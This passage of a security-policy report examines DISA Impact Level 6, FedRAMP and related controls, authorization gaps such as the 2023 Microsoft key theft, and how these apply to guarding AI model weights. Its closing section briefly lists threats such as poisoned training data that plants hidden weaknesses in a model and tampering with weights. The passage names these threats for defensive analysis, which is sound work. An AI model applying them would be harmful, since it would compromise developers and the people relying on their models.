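| SC-7(26) | The system connects to an outside network only through a boundary protection device that the organization has specified |
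| PE-19(1) | Equipment and cabling meet national rules against eavesdropping on electromagnetic emissions |

Several of these controls address ways of stealing information that the baselines barely cover. A repair technician with no account on the system can still attach a device to a server, and a phone on a desk can record a conversation or photograph a screen. The same methods would work against a developer's model weights or the passwords and keys that protect them.

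A company could copy some of these measures without government involvement. It could ban phones from the rooms that hold its weights, or put a specified device on every outside connection. It could not copy the clearances, because only the government can grant them, and it does so for people who need access to classified information. A developer guarding unclassified weights would have to rely on its own background checks, without the investigative powers and records available to the government.

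## Impact Level 6: how it is put together and what it adds

To host Secret information at Impact Level 6, a cloud provider must meet FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 and the Classified Information Overlay, as well as further rules about buildings, networks and staff. DISA sets out these requirements in its guide for cloud providers. According to Executive Gov (2024), DISA issued the first version in June 2024, moving to Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue. The January 2025 release appears to be the latest.

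### The four levels

The department assigns a level mainly by the kind of information a service will hold. It merged the old Levels 1 and 3 into Levels 2 and 4 some years ago, which explains the gaps in the numbering. DISA builds the levels as follows:

| Level | Information | FedRAMP baseline | Controls from CNSSI 1253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and other unclassified information that needs little protection | Moderate | None |
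| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Moderate | Moderate confidentiality and integrity |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection | High | High confidentiality and integrity |
| 5, national security systems | Unclassified information on those systems | High | High confidentiality and integrity, with the "+" controls |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | High | High confidentiality and integrity, with the "+" controls and the Classified Information Overlay |

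From Level 4 up, other overlays can add controls for particular kinds of data.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information the government creates or holds that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard. It excludes information that a private company keeps on its own systems, unless that information came from an executive agency or someone acting for one. A developer's own model weights would therefore normally not be CUI.

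The levels differ in how much credit a provider gets for an existing FedRAMP approval. A service with FedRAMP Moderate or High qualifies for Level 2 automatically. One with FedRAMP High can reach Level 4 after a few more checks, including a review of the provider's policy on security clearances. At Levels 5 and 6, an assessor must also test the service against the department's own requirements.

Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, reported in September that ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government had both received approval at Level 5. Each approval covers only that product, not the company's other systems.

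DISA's scale ends at Level 6. Information above Secret falls under other policies, and the intelligence agencies offer separate cloud services for it. If a news report mentions "Impact Level 7", the writer probably means a Top Secret system, but the label does not come from DISA's guide.

### How the control lists combine

In the notation used above for CNSSI 1253, the controls for Level 6 are roughly

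L6 = F ∪ P ∪ C(H) ∪ I(H) ∪ O,

where F is FedRAMP High, P is FedRAMP+, C(H) and I(H) are the CNSSI 1253 controls for high confidentiality and high integrity, and O is the Classified Information Overlay. The formula is approximate because an overlay can also change or remove controls.

FedRAMP High already contains NIST's whole high baseline, so most of the additional controls are those that CNSS marks "+". Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024) estimates that a Level 5 service may have to meet about 178 additional controls and parameters if it counts as a national security system. Added to the 410 controls in FedRAMP High, that would make nearly 600 items before the Classified Information Overlay is applied.

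For a developer worried about theft, Level 6 combines the strengths of FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253. But even FedRAMP+ does not add the control for dual authorization, AC-3(2).

The formula has no term for availability. DISA writes the Level 6 rating as HHx, where the x means that customers have to settle availability in their contracts. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion guide for customers, has a separate list of controls to cover in those contracts.

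Level 6 still includes the availability controls from FedRAMP High, and assessors check the service against them. An AI developer that copied the whole Level 6 list would also need the alternate sites and emergency power that an H-H-L rating under CNSSI 1253 leaves out.

DISA's table of the levels also uses an outdated reference for the CNSSI 1253 controls, "Table D1", which since 2022 has covered only access control. DISA must mean all 20 tables, because elsewhere it requires Level 6 services to meet the CNSSI 1253 high baseline.

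### "Serious" harm and a high baseline

DISA describes the harm at Levels 5 and 6 as a "serious adverse effect", which is NIST's wording for a moderate rating, not a high one. This description does not match the baselines DISA sets for those levels.

DISA does not explain the difference. The wording is probably left over from when these levels had a moderate baseline. DISA gave existing services at Levels 5 and 6 until the end of 2025 to adopt the Revision 5 requirements and told them to submit a plan for the "move to the High baseline", which implies that at least some had met a lower one. The same description appears under Level 4, where it is accurate.

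DISA says that Level 6 is for classified data or for unclassified data whose disclosure could have a serious adverse effect, so another possible reading is that "serious" describes only the unclassified data.

The classification system also uses the word "serious". Information is Secret if its disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". That scale is separate from NIST's, and a Secret system can still rate high on NIST's. Assessors test a Level 6 service against the high baselines, so a provider can't justify a lower baseline by citing the word "serious" in the definition of Secret.

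### What FedRAMP+ adds

DISA created FedRAMP+ mainly because the Defense Department has to rate its systems under CNSSI 1253. The FedRAMP+ list has about 30 entries. Some are new controls, and others only set a parameter for a control that FedRAMP already requires. These are some of the entries that apply at Level 6:

| Control | What it requires | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AC-7 | Lock an account after repeated failed logins | For privileged users, three attempts, or five with a token for the Secret network; an administrator must unlock the account |
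| SA-9(5) | Keep processing and data in approved places | The US, its territories or other places under US jurisdiction |
| SA-9(6) | The customer alone controls the keys to its encrypted data | No blank to fill in |
| SA-9(7) | The customer can check that nobody has altered its data on the provider's system | No blank to fill in |
| SC-12(6) | The customer keeps physical control of the keys when the provider encrypts stored data | No blank to fill in |
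| SC-18(4) | Email programs, document editors and similar software must not run embedded code automatically | Ask the user for permission first |
| MA-5(4) | Foreign nationals may maintain a classified system only if an allied government owns it or shares it with the US | No blank to fill in |

The two controls on keys matter most to a company that rents storage for model weights. If only the customer has the keys, a provider employee who copies the stored file gets encrypted data. The protection is weaker while the model runs, because the servers then need the decrypted weights.

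For many other entries, DISA tells providers to use the Defense Department's standard value. When Schellman reviewed the list, those values came from CNSSI 1253. The password standard called for 12 characters with a mix of upper- and lowercase letters, numbers and special characters, and users had to change at least half the characters whenever they changed their password.

In a few places, DISA accepts FedRAMP's value instead of the department's own, and FedRAMP's can be stricter. Under PS-4, which covers people who leave, FedRAMP High required providers to cut off access within one hour. The Defense Department required it the same day for a dismissal and within five working days for a resignation. FedRAMP has since withdrawn most of its values, so some of DISA's references may now point to values that no longer exist.

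At Level 6, any values in the Classified Information Overlay take precedence over those in FedRAMP+.

### A closed Secret network

At Level 6, DISA removes much of the freedom that the control lists leave providers in designing a service. The service has to be a closed Secret enclave that contains only its processing, its storage and the systems administrators use to manage it.

The management systems are an attractive target because whoever controls them can often control every server in the service. At Levels 4 and 5, DISA accepts that a commercial provider may run them from a network connected to its corporate offices and the internet. That network may also manage the provider's other services around the world.

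At Level 6, the management systems must run on dedicated Secret infrastructure. Administrators log in with a hardware token issued for the Secret network. Management traffic is encrypted even inside that network, so that people with clearances but no need to know can't read it.

This blocks some common attacks. A thief who stole an administrator's office password would have no connection through which to use it. The thief would have to get into the Secret network, recruit someone with access, or tamper with equipment before it was installed. To address tampering, DISA requires a supply chain plan that explains how the provider avoids counterfeit or malicious components.

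The enclave is closed to the public but has outside connections. Customers reach it through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, or through other approved circuits. Other federal agencies and some contractors also connect to SIPRNet. Part of the route to a commercial data center may run over an ordinary telecom company's lines, with traffic encrypted using algorithms the National Security Agency (NSA) has chosen for national security systems. DISA also allows for some users on the internet, such as executives with special travel equipment, but they must use the same algorithms and enter through approved gateways.

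A cloud access point, which includes a firewall and intrusion detection, sits between the service and SIPRNet. Its main purpose is to protect the department's network from the cloud service. DISA warns that the access point does not protect the applications in the cloud, which need their own defenses.

The firewall blocks connections that start in the cloud unless someone has specifically authorized them, but it lets through replies to requests from the department's side. Malware inside the service would therefore have trouble opening its own connection to send a file out. But someone with a stolen SIPRNet account could retrieve the file if the account had permission. A company guarding model weights would also need to limit what leaves in response to requests.

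Any transfer from a Level 6 service to one at a lower level needs an authorizing official's approval, and the customer or provider has to monitor the connection for unauthorized traffic. The connection may also need a cross-domain solution.

### Dedicated hardware in an approved building

DISA requires a Level 6 service to run on hardware that only federal customers use, physically separate from everyone else's systems, including those of private companies and state and local governments. Federal customers may share servers if software keeps their systems apart, which DISA calls logical separation.

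Logical separation can fail because, as DISA notes, attackers may exploit flaws in the virtualization software that divides one physical server among several customers, or in the systems that manage that software. Dedicated hardware keeps outsiders from attempting this as paying customers, but an intruder in one agency's system could still try to reach another's. A private developer that put several research teams on one cluster would have a similar problem, even with no outside customers.

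Level 5 also requires physical separation from non-federal customers, although DISA's general discussion of separation suggests that logical separation is enough at that level. DISA says the Level 5 rules are under review.

The bigger change at Level 6 is that the hardware must be in a facility approved for information at least as highly classified as what the service holds. In the Defense Department's own data centers, this means a "secure room" approved for open storage, where classified material can stay outside a safe. Servers need such a room because they run day and night.

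DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024) requires customers to verify that DISA's catalog lists a service as approved at Level 6 before they put classified information on rented infrastructure.

DISA's guide does not require a Level 6 service to be in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for certain intelligence information that needs stricter handling than ordinary Secret material. A provider could still put the service in a SCIF or another more restricted space, but its staff would then have to meet that space's stricter entry rules.

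### Encryption and keys

The main encryption rules apply at every level. DISA requires stored data to be encrypted and the customer to control the keys from creation to destruction. The customer can keep the keys on the department's own network, rent a hardware security module (a device built to guard keys) that only the customer manages, or use the provider's key management service if the NSA has evaluated and approved it. The evaluation takes at least three months.

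The provider's key service must also keep each customer's keys separate, use a decrypted key only in the process that needs it, and erase that key from memory as soon as possible. DISA wants the provider to be able to detect insiders who might misuse keys, deliberately or by accident.

Customers who control the encryption keys have a reliable way to destroy data. A cloud provider may have copies on many disks and in several backups, and may have trouble finding them all. With cryptographic erasure, the customer deletes the only key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This works best when each key covers a small amount of data, since deleting a widely used key could make other files unreadable too.

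A developer could use the same method to retire an old model. This would make forgotten backups useless to a later thief, but would not affect weights that someone had already stolen and decrypted.

The rule has an exception for cloud applications that can't support encryption with keys under the department's control. The customer can analyze the risk and its authorizing official can accept it, but the customer then has no highly reliable way to confirm that the provider has destroyed the data.

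Data can also leak from old storage devices. In the department's own facilities, a Level 6 provider may not reuse them at a lower classification. It must follow the NSA's manual for removing the data.

### Who may work on the service

DISA sets citizenship rules and minimum background investigations for provider staff. Federal investigations run from Tier 1 to Tier 5. Tier 3 is the standard investigation for a Secret clearance, and Tier 5 is for Top Secret.

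| Level | Who may have access | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anyone, including foreign nationals | Tier 1 |
| 4 | US citizens, nationals and "US persons", who include permanent residents | Tier 2 |
| 5 | Same as Level 4 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 with access to customer data |
| 6 | US citizens only | Tier 3, or Tier 5 if the job could affect the whole government or operations worldwide |

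The citizenship rule covers everyone with access to the systems, even people who never open customer files. An AI company with many foreign researchers and engineers would have to deny all of them access to its Level 6 systems, including permanent residents who could work at Level 5.

One FedRAMP+ entry, PS-3(4), seems to contradict this by allowing administrators at Levels 4 to 6 to be US persons. But the entry refers readers to the main staff rules, which limit Level 6 to citizens, and the Classified Information Overlay takes precedence over FedRAMP+, so a company should not rely on the looser wording.

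At Level 6, an administrator with a Tier 3 investigation may work on systems with government-wide or worldwide impact if the provider grants elevated access only when a task requires it. The supervising administrator needs a Tier 5 investigation. The provider must also have at least five people with Tier 5 investigations to attend higher-level meetings with the government, a requirement that a small company might find difficult to meet.

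Cleaners and repair workers need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort, even if they never log in. The company's top executives need clearances too, or the company has to show that the executives can get them. Level 6 is also the only level that requires commercial providers to meet the Defense Department's own training and certification standards for cybersecurity staff.

### Testing and reporting

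The Defense Department can run its own penetration tests on a Level 6 service at any time, in coordination with the provider. Previously, according to Schellman, the provider was responsible for the tests and the department only observed the assessor the provider had hired. This change makes it harder for a provider to limit testing to the parts of its service that it expects to pass. DISA's guide does not specify how often the department will run its own tests.

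DISA also sets deadlines for providers:

- report an incident within one hour of deciding that it is reportable
- fix high and critical weaknesses within 30 days, and moderate ones within 90
- give 30 days' notice of a significant change to the service
- give six months' notice of a possible change in the company's ownership

The deadline for fixing weaknesses is fairly generous, since a skilled attacker could exploit a critical flaw in much less than 30 days. However, the closed network would make many flaws harder to reach. The notice of a change in ownership gives customers time to remove their data if, for example, a foreign investor wants to buy the provider.

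Customers must make sure that providers follow national rules on insider threats, which include monitoring what users do on the system. More requirements may follow. GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* describes a Pentagon memo ordering a review of cloud providers' insider threat programs, which GovWin expects to lead to further reporting.

### The contract comes first

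A company that wants to host a Level 6 service in its own data center has to take several steps in order:

1. A Defense Department organization agrees to sponsor the service.
2. The company gets a contract that involves classified information. The contract includes a form called a DD-254, which specifies the security requirements for the classified work.
3. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants a facility clearance, which the contract makes possible. The people who will manage the service also get clearances.
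4. An independent assessor tests the service. DISA and DCSA check the results together, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization.

The customer then makes its own decision about whether to put its classified information on the service.

This order conflicts with the department's usual purchasing rule that a commercial cloud service needs a provisional authorization before the department awards the contract. A provider new to Level 6 can't get the authorization without a cleared facility, and can't get the facility cleared without a classified contract. DISA acknowledges that authorization before a contract is "impossible" unless the provider already has the service in a cleared facility under another contract.

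Established defense contractors therefore have a considerable advantage. The purchasing rules contain two exceptions that could help a newcomer. The department's chief information officer can waive the requirement for prior authorization. The department can also award a contract before authorization if the provider will run a private service from a government facility, but the service still needs authorization before use.

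An AI company could also build on a cloud that already handles Secret information. In June, Konkel (2026) reported on one such service from Amazon in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. A company that offered its software to the department on an authorized cloud would inherit many of that cloud's protections, but it would still need a separate authorization for the software.

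Some of DISA's instructions for the assessment are out of date. They describe approval by the defunct Joint Authorization Board as the preferred starting point for Levels 4 and 5, and they assume that a provider will use FedRAMP's Rev5 process. DISA will have to decide how a service certified under FedRAMP 20x can qualify.

As with FedRAMP, an AI developer that only wants to protect its own weights cannot use any of these routes, because it has no government customer to sponsor it. DISA also defines a cloud service as something a provider offers to a customer, and excludes hardware an organization assembles for its own use. A private training cluster could therefore meet every technical requirement for Level 6 and still be ineligible for authorization.

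## What an authorization covers and what it leaves out

An authorized service can still lose its customers' data to foreign spies. People who call a service "authorized" may mean any of three claims, each based on different evidence.

| Claim | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The service meets its controls | An independent assessor | Documents and tests from the time of the assessment |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A government official | The assessor's findings, weighed against the agency's need for the service |
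| The service can withstand a particular attacker | Nobody certifies this | Penetration tests and real attacks, which give a partial answer |

Attackers may still breach a service that meets all its controls if they use a method the controls don't address. An official may also accept a service that fails some controls, because the agency needs it or already depends on it. Both have happened with Microsoft's government email services.

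### Two decisions

The Defense Department normally assesses outside IT services without formally authorizing them. For commercial cloud services, its chief information officer requires two separate decisions.

DISA grants a provisional authorization when it considers a service secure enough for data at a given Impact Level. The authorization also covers the risk of connecting the service to DoD networks. DISA describes it as a "provisional or partial risk acceptance", because DISA can't account for what each customer will do with the service.

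The customer's own authorizing official makes the second decision, an authorization to operate, which accepts the risk of one particular use. Suppose two Army offices rent the same Level 5 storage service. One stores maintenance manuals and gives ten people access, while the other stores deployment plans and gives hundreds of contractors access. The provisional authorization is the same for both, but the second office takes a much larger risk. Its official could refuse to authorize that use, or could ask the provider for extra protections and write them into the contract.

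The decision to accept a risk is specific to the organization that makes it. DISA tells its staff to examine civilian agencies' authorizations carefully, because those agencies may have accepted risks that the Defense Department should not.

Civilian agencies also make their own decisions, but FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires them to base those decisions on the existing certification package. The Defense Department can issue a single "enterprise" authorization to operate for a service it wants to offer throughout the department, and any part of the department may then rely on it.

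DISA can revoke a provisional authorization if the provider loses its FedRAMP approval or stops meeting its obligations. It calls revocation "an extreme measure" and first tries to work with the provider to resolve the problems.

### Where the boundary runs

The position of the authorization boundary depends on how much of the system the customer runs. DISA divides the work by type of service:

| Type of service | Covered by the provider's authorization | Covered by the customer's authorization |
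|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (rented servers and storage) | Networks, storage, physical servers and the software that divides them into virtual machines | The virtual machines, their operating systems, applications and stored data |
| Platform (a ready-made environment for the customer's programs) | Usually the operating systems and platform software as well | The customer's own programs, and any part of the platform it manages |
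| Software (a finished application) | The application and everything that supports it | User accounts, and the customer's rules for using the application |

A developer that stored its model weights on authorized infrastructure would get guarded buildings and well-managed hardware. The provider's authorization wouldn't cover whether the developer had updated its operating systems or which of its employees could read the weights. A customer using a finished application such as a chatbot, by contrast, depends on the provider for almost all its protection.

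Some things that look like part of a service are outside the authorization boundary. *Office 365 GCC High and DoD*, Microsoft's description of its two most restricted government office suites, excludes customer support from the boundary. Microsoft warns users to confirm that support staff are allowed to see sensitive information before sharing it with them. An employee who attaches a confidential document to a support request has sent it outside the boundary, even if the request concerns an authorized product.

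### What passes from one service to another

Many cloud services run on other cloud services. In DISA's example, company A offers an application that runs on company B's servers in company C's data center. Company A inherits B's and C's compliance with the controls they operate, along with any failures. It remains responsible to the government for the whole arrangement, so it needs to impose the same requirements on B and C by contract.

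Company B's service doesn't need its own provisional authorization. If it has none, the assessor examines it as part of company A's application, but company B can't advertise it as authorized. If it has one and loses it, company A may lose its authorization too. DISA does not authorize data centers on their own. For unclassified services, assessors check the building as part of the service it houses.

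Inheritance does not extend automatically to a second copy of a service. If a provider builds another version of an authorized service on the department's premises, DISA can use the earlier assessment as background, but someone has to reassess the parts that depend on the new hardware and location. Similarly, copying model weights from an authorized service to another data center does not copy the service's guards, access rules or monitoring.

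### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The main public source is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, found that the hackers had entered accounts at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

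When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens without anyone's password. That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checks let it open business and government accounts too. The board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

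Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for keys in use too long. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board called the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked.

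The board does not give the authorization level of the services involved. ProPublica identifies the government service as Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), the less restricted of its main government office suites. FedRAMP's official listing, *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, shows that GCC has been certified at Class C, formerly Moderate, since November 2014 and has 97 agency authorizations. Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC* refers to FedRAMP accreditation "at a High Impact level", but FedRAMP's listing is better evidence of what FedRAMP approved.

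The hackers therefore breached a service authorized at Moderate, so the case doesn't show whether High would have stopped them. The extra logging and monitoring at High might have helped. SC-12(1), the enhancement that High adds on encryption keys, would not have helped, because it deals with lost keys, not stolen ones. The board blamed both Microsoft and the federal rules, which it found "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". It asked NIST to add the board's technical recommendations to the control catalogue and FedRAMP to reexamine older authorizations. NIST's August 2025 update left the baselines unchanged.

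The board does not name any FedRAMP control that Microsoft failed, and it does not say whether the government service's assessors had ever examined the consumer identity system that the key came from. If that system was outside the authorization boundary, the assessors had no reason to test it, even though a key from it could open government mailboxes.

A customer, the State Department, caught the intrusion. It had paid for Microsoft's more detailed logs and had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule raised alerts on June 16, and the department contacted Microsoft the same day. The Commerce Department had not bought those logs, so it could not review what the hackers had done before Microsoft told it about the breach. Microsoft first dated the theft there to June 21, but later found that the hackers had had access since June 6.

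The logs existed only because the customer had paid extra, and were useful only because its staff had studied them for years. The board wanted FedRAMP to make providers supply such logs at no additional cost. A developer renting storage for its weights could require the same in its contract, but it would still need people who knew what normal access looked like.

### Engineers in China

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to maintain Defense Department cloud systems. US-based staff, known as "digital escorts", supervised their work. Microsoft had not told the department about the arrangement. Pentagon rules barred foreign nationals from accessing the department's most sensitive data, and DISA's current staff rules exclude them at Level 4 and above.

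Microsoft defended the program as "tightly monitored" but said after the story appeared that it would stop using engineers in China for the department's work. The department opened an investigation. Officials said the practice could have compromised national security, though ProPublica did not report any theft.

An escort can satisfy a staff rule even when the engineer being escorted decides what happens on the system. If the engineer supplies the commands and the escort enters or approves them, the escort protects the system only if they understand the commands well enough to refuse a harmful one, a skill that a background check does not measure.

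Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High, its more restricted suite for civilian agencies and contractors. The Justice Department, a GCC High customer, allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. The written security plan Microsoft gave the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, but a department employee told ProPublica that officials had learned of the practice from the news outlet's reporting.

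An authorizing official can't knowingly accept a risk that the evidence omits. FedRAMP's new Security Decision Record is meant to give agencies evidence of outcomes rather than plans, but it would reveal a similar arrangement only if the provider recorded it or an assessor asked who the commands came from.

### A review that ended without confidence

ProPublica's March 2026 investigation of GCC High is the most detailed recent evidence on the quality of FedRAMP reviews. The Justice Department authorized the product in early 2020, after an outside assessor examined it. FedRAMP then began its own review and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams. Microsoft sent partial answers over several years.

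By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but it still lacked the diagrams and ended the process. A new team restarted the review in 2024 but examined only two of the product's many services, email and Teams. The team found problems with how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

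FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. Agencies could use the product during the review, and by then several depended on it. The reviewers concluded that refusing authorization would disrupt those agencies and that it was better to authorize the product with conditions. FedRAMP warned customers of unknown risks in a report attached to the authorization.

The official who accepts a risk may therefore have little choice. Once an agency has moved its email to a service, it may stay despite serious doubts about security because leaving would cost too much. An AI developer would face the same pressure if it reviewed a data center only after training had begun there.

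The investigation also raised doubts about the assessors, who are chosen and paid by the company they assess. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said that the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

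Microsoft's main representative gave ProPublica a different account of the dispute, saying that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so there was "always something missing". Microsoft has also described repeated exchanges with reviewers as a normal part of a rigorous High assessment. Disagreement over diagram format could explain some of the delay, but not the second team's findings, because that team had set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence.

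ProPublica relied partly on unnamed sources, GCC High was an unusually large and old product, and one case isn't enough to judge the average review. But FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, so it is in a weaker position to challenge a large provider than it was in 2020.

### The case for the programs

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. A shared assessment gives them common evidence and saves repeated work. The alternative to a cloud service was often an older system in a government data center, and the Justice Department considered Microsoft's GCC High an improvement on such systems.

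The reviews also find real problems. One FedRAMP reviewer told Justice officials that each time the team saw inside a hidden part of Microsoft's service, it found an issue. FedRAMP did not get full access to those parts, but it identified what was missing and warned its customers. Blocked attacks rarely lead to public investigations, so the well-known failures are a biased sample, and the number of attacks the required controls have stopped is unknown.

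The risk of prosecution also gives vendors some reason not to mislead agencies or assessors. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its deficiencies from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. A developer that assessed its own storage of model weights would have no government customer to mislead, so it would probably face less legal pressure to describe its weaknesses honestly.

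The programs' defenders can also point out that the agencies do not promise security. FedRAMP says its certification classes measure how much information a provider supplies, not a product's "security level". The General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". DISA does not warrant that its specified settings will make a system completely secure.

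This defense is only partly convincing. A 2024 White House memo expected FedRAMP to be an expert program that could check providers' security claims itself. The narrower description leaves more of the judgment to agencies, many of which lack the staff for a thorough review. If FedRAMP checks only that the information is sufficient, and the agency assumes that FedRAMP has checked the security, nobody may have checked the security.

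### AI models on government networks

The largest test of these arrangements for AI is GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's portal for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

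*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are approved at Impact Level 5, so users may enter sensitive unclassified material but nothing classified.

The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but dropped the plan after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Meeting the security controls is therefore necessary for a place on the portal, but not sufficient.

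Commercial models also run on the department's classified systems. On September 10, a senior Pentagon official said that about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included all such work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and operations, where users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

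Vincent does not report an Impact Level for those classified deployments, and the Level 5 approvals don't cover them. A version of ChatGPT on a classified network would need its own approval (Level 6, for a cloud service holding Secret data), even if it used the same weights as the version on GenAI.mil.

### The other copies of the weights

A model has to be present on the servers that run it, so a government AI service usually contains a copy of the weights. Under DISA's definition, the boundary of a finished application includes everything that supports it, which should cover that copy. Applying the definition to a typical AI developer gives roughly this result:

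| Item | Does the service's authorization cover it? |
|---|---|
| Government users' prompts, files and answers | Yes, while they are in the service |
| The copy of the weights that serves those users | Yes |
| Copies that serve commercial customers elsewhere | No |
| The training cluster, and the versions of the model saved there | No |
| The developer's office network | Partly |

The government's main concern is its own data, and for that purpose the boundary is in a sensible place. A thief who wants the model has no reason to attack the best-protected copy. If the chances of theft from each location are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is

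P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the chances for the individual locations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's training cluster and its commercial service each have a 10% chance of losing the weights. The total is 19%. Adding a government copy with only a 1% chance raises the total to 19.8%. Excellent security around the new copy keeps the increase small, but does nothing for the other two.

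If someone tampered with a model in the training cluster, the altered version could reach the government service as an ordinary update. The controls inside the boundary would then protect a model that was already compromised. Testing before release might catch the change, depending on what the testers look for.

DISA places the provider's corporate network, policies and buildings on the provider's side of the boundary, because the service inherits the company's protections and remaining risks. But the authorization covers only one service, so Level 5 approval for ChatGPT does not establish that OpenAI's offices are secure enough to hold its model weights.

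Microsoft's experience suggests why this gap matters. In 2021, the group behind the email theft entered Microsoft's corporate network through the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that the signing key left its secure environment by mistake and the hackers found it through an engineer's account, but it has no direct evidence for this. Model weights could leak in the same way if a researcher copied them to a less protected machine to investigate a fault.

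## What training systems and model weights must be protected from

An AI developer has four main kinds of asset to protect: its model weights, its training methods and code, its training data, and the outputs of its models. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want confidentiality, integrity and availability for all of them. The draft does not rank the three objectives, but each asset has a main weak point:

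| Asset | Main concern | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Confidentiality, then integrity | Copy the file and run the model, or alter it so that the model misbehaves |
| Training methods and code | Confidentiality | Learn how to train a comparable model for less |
| Training data | Integrity | Plant material that gives the model a hidden weakness |
| Model outputs | Confidentiality | Collect enough answers to train an imitation |

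Sabotage of the training cluster is a further threat, because a state that can't steal a rival's model may settle for delaying it.

### Why theft of weights is permanent

A developer that notices tampering can restore the weights from a clean backup, and it can repair a damaged cluster. But it cannot cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen password, and the thief may have made more copies before anyone notices the theft.

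*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, focuses on the weights because a thief who has them can avoid almost all the expense of building the model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running models of that generation at less than half a cent per 750 words.

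According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, has already leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

Two features of model weights help the defender. The files are very large, already terabytes in 2024, so copying one takes time and produces unusual traffic. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep the weights on a few machines and let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult.

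### Methods, data and outputs

Training methods have neither advantage. A researcher can explain a valuable technique in a few sentences, and many colleagues need to know it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result.

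Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such methods. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference. The main defense they propose is to divide the knowledge so that fewer people know all of it and fewer machines hold it. At the strictest levels, this could mean isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Protecting methods this way would probably slow research more than guarding weights does, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and documents as well as access to a file.

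Methods have a separate five-level scale, so a company could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. A company that wants to protect its methods still has to secure its weights, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

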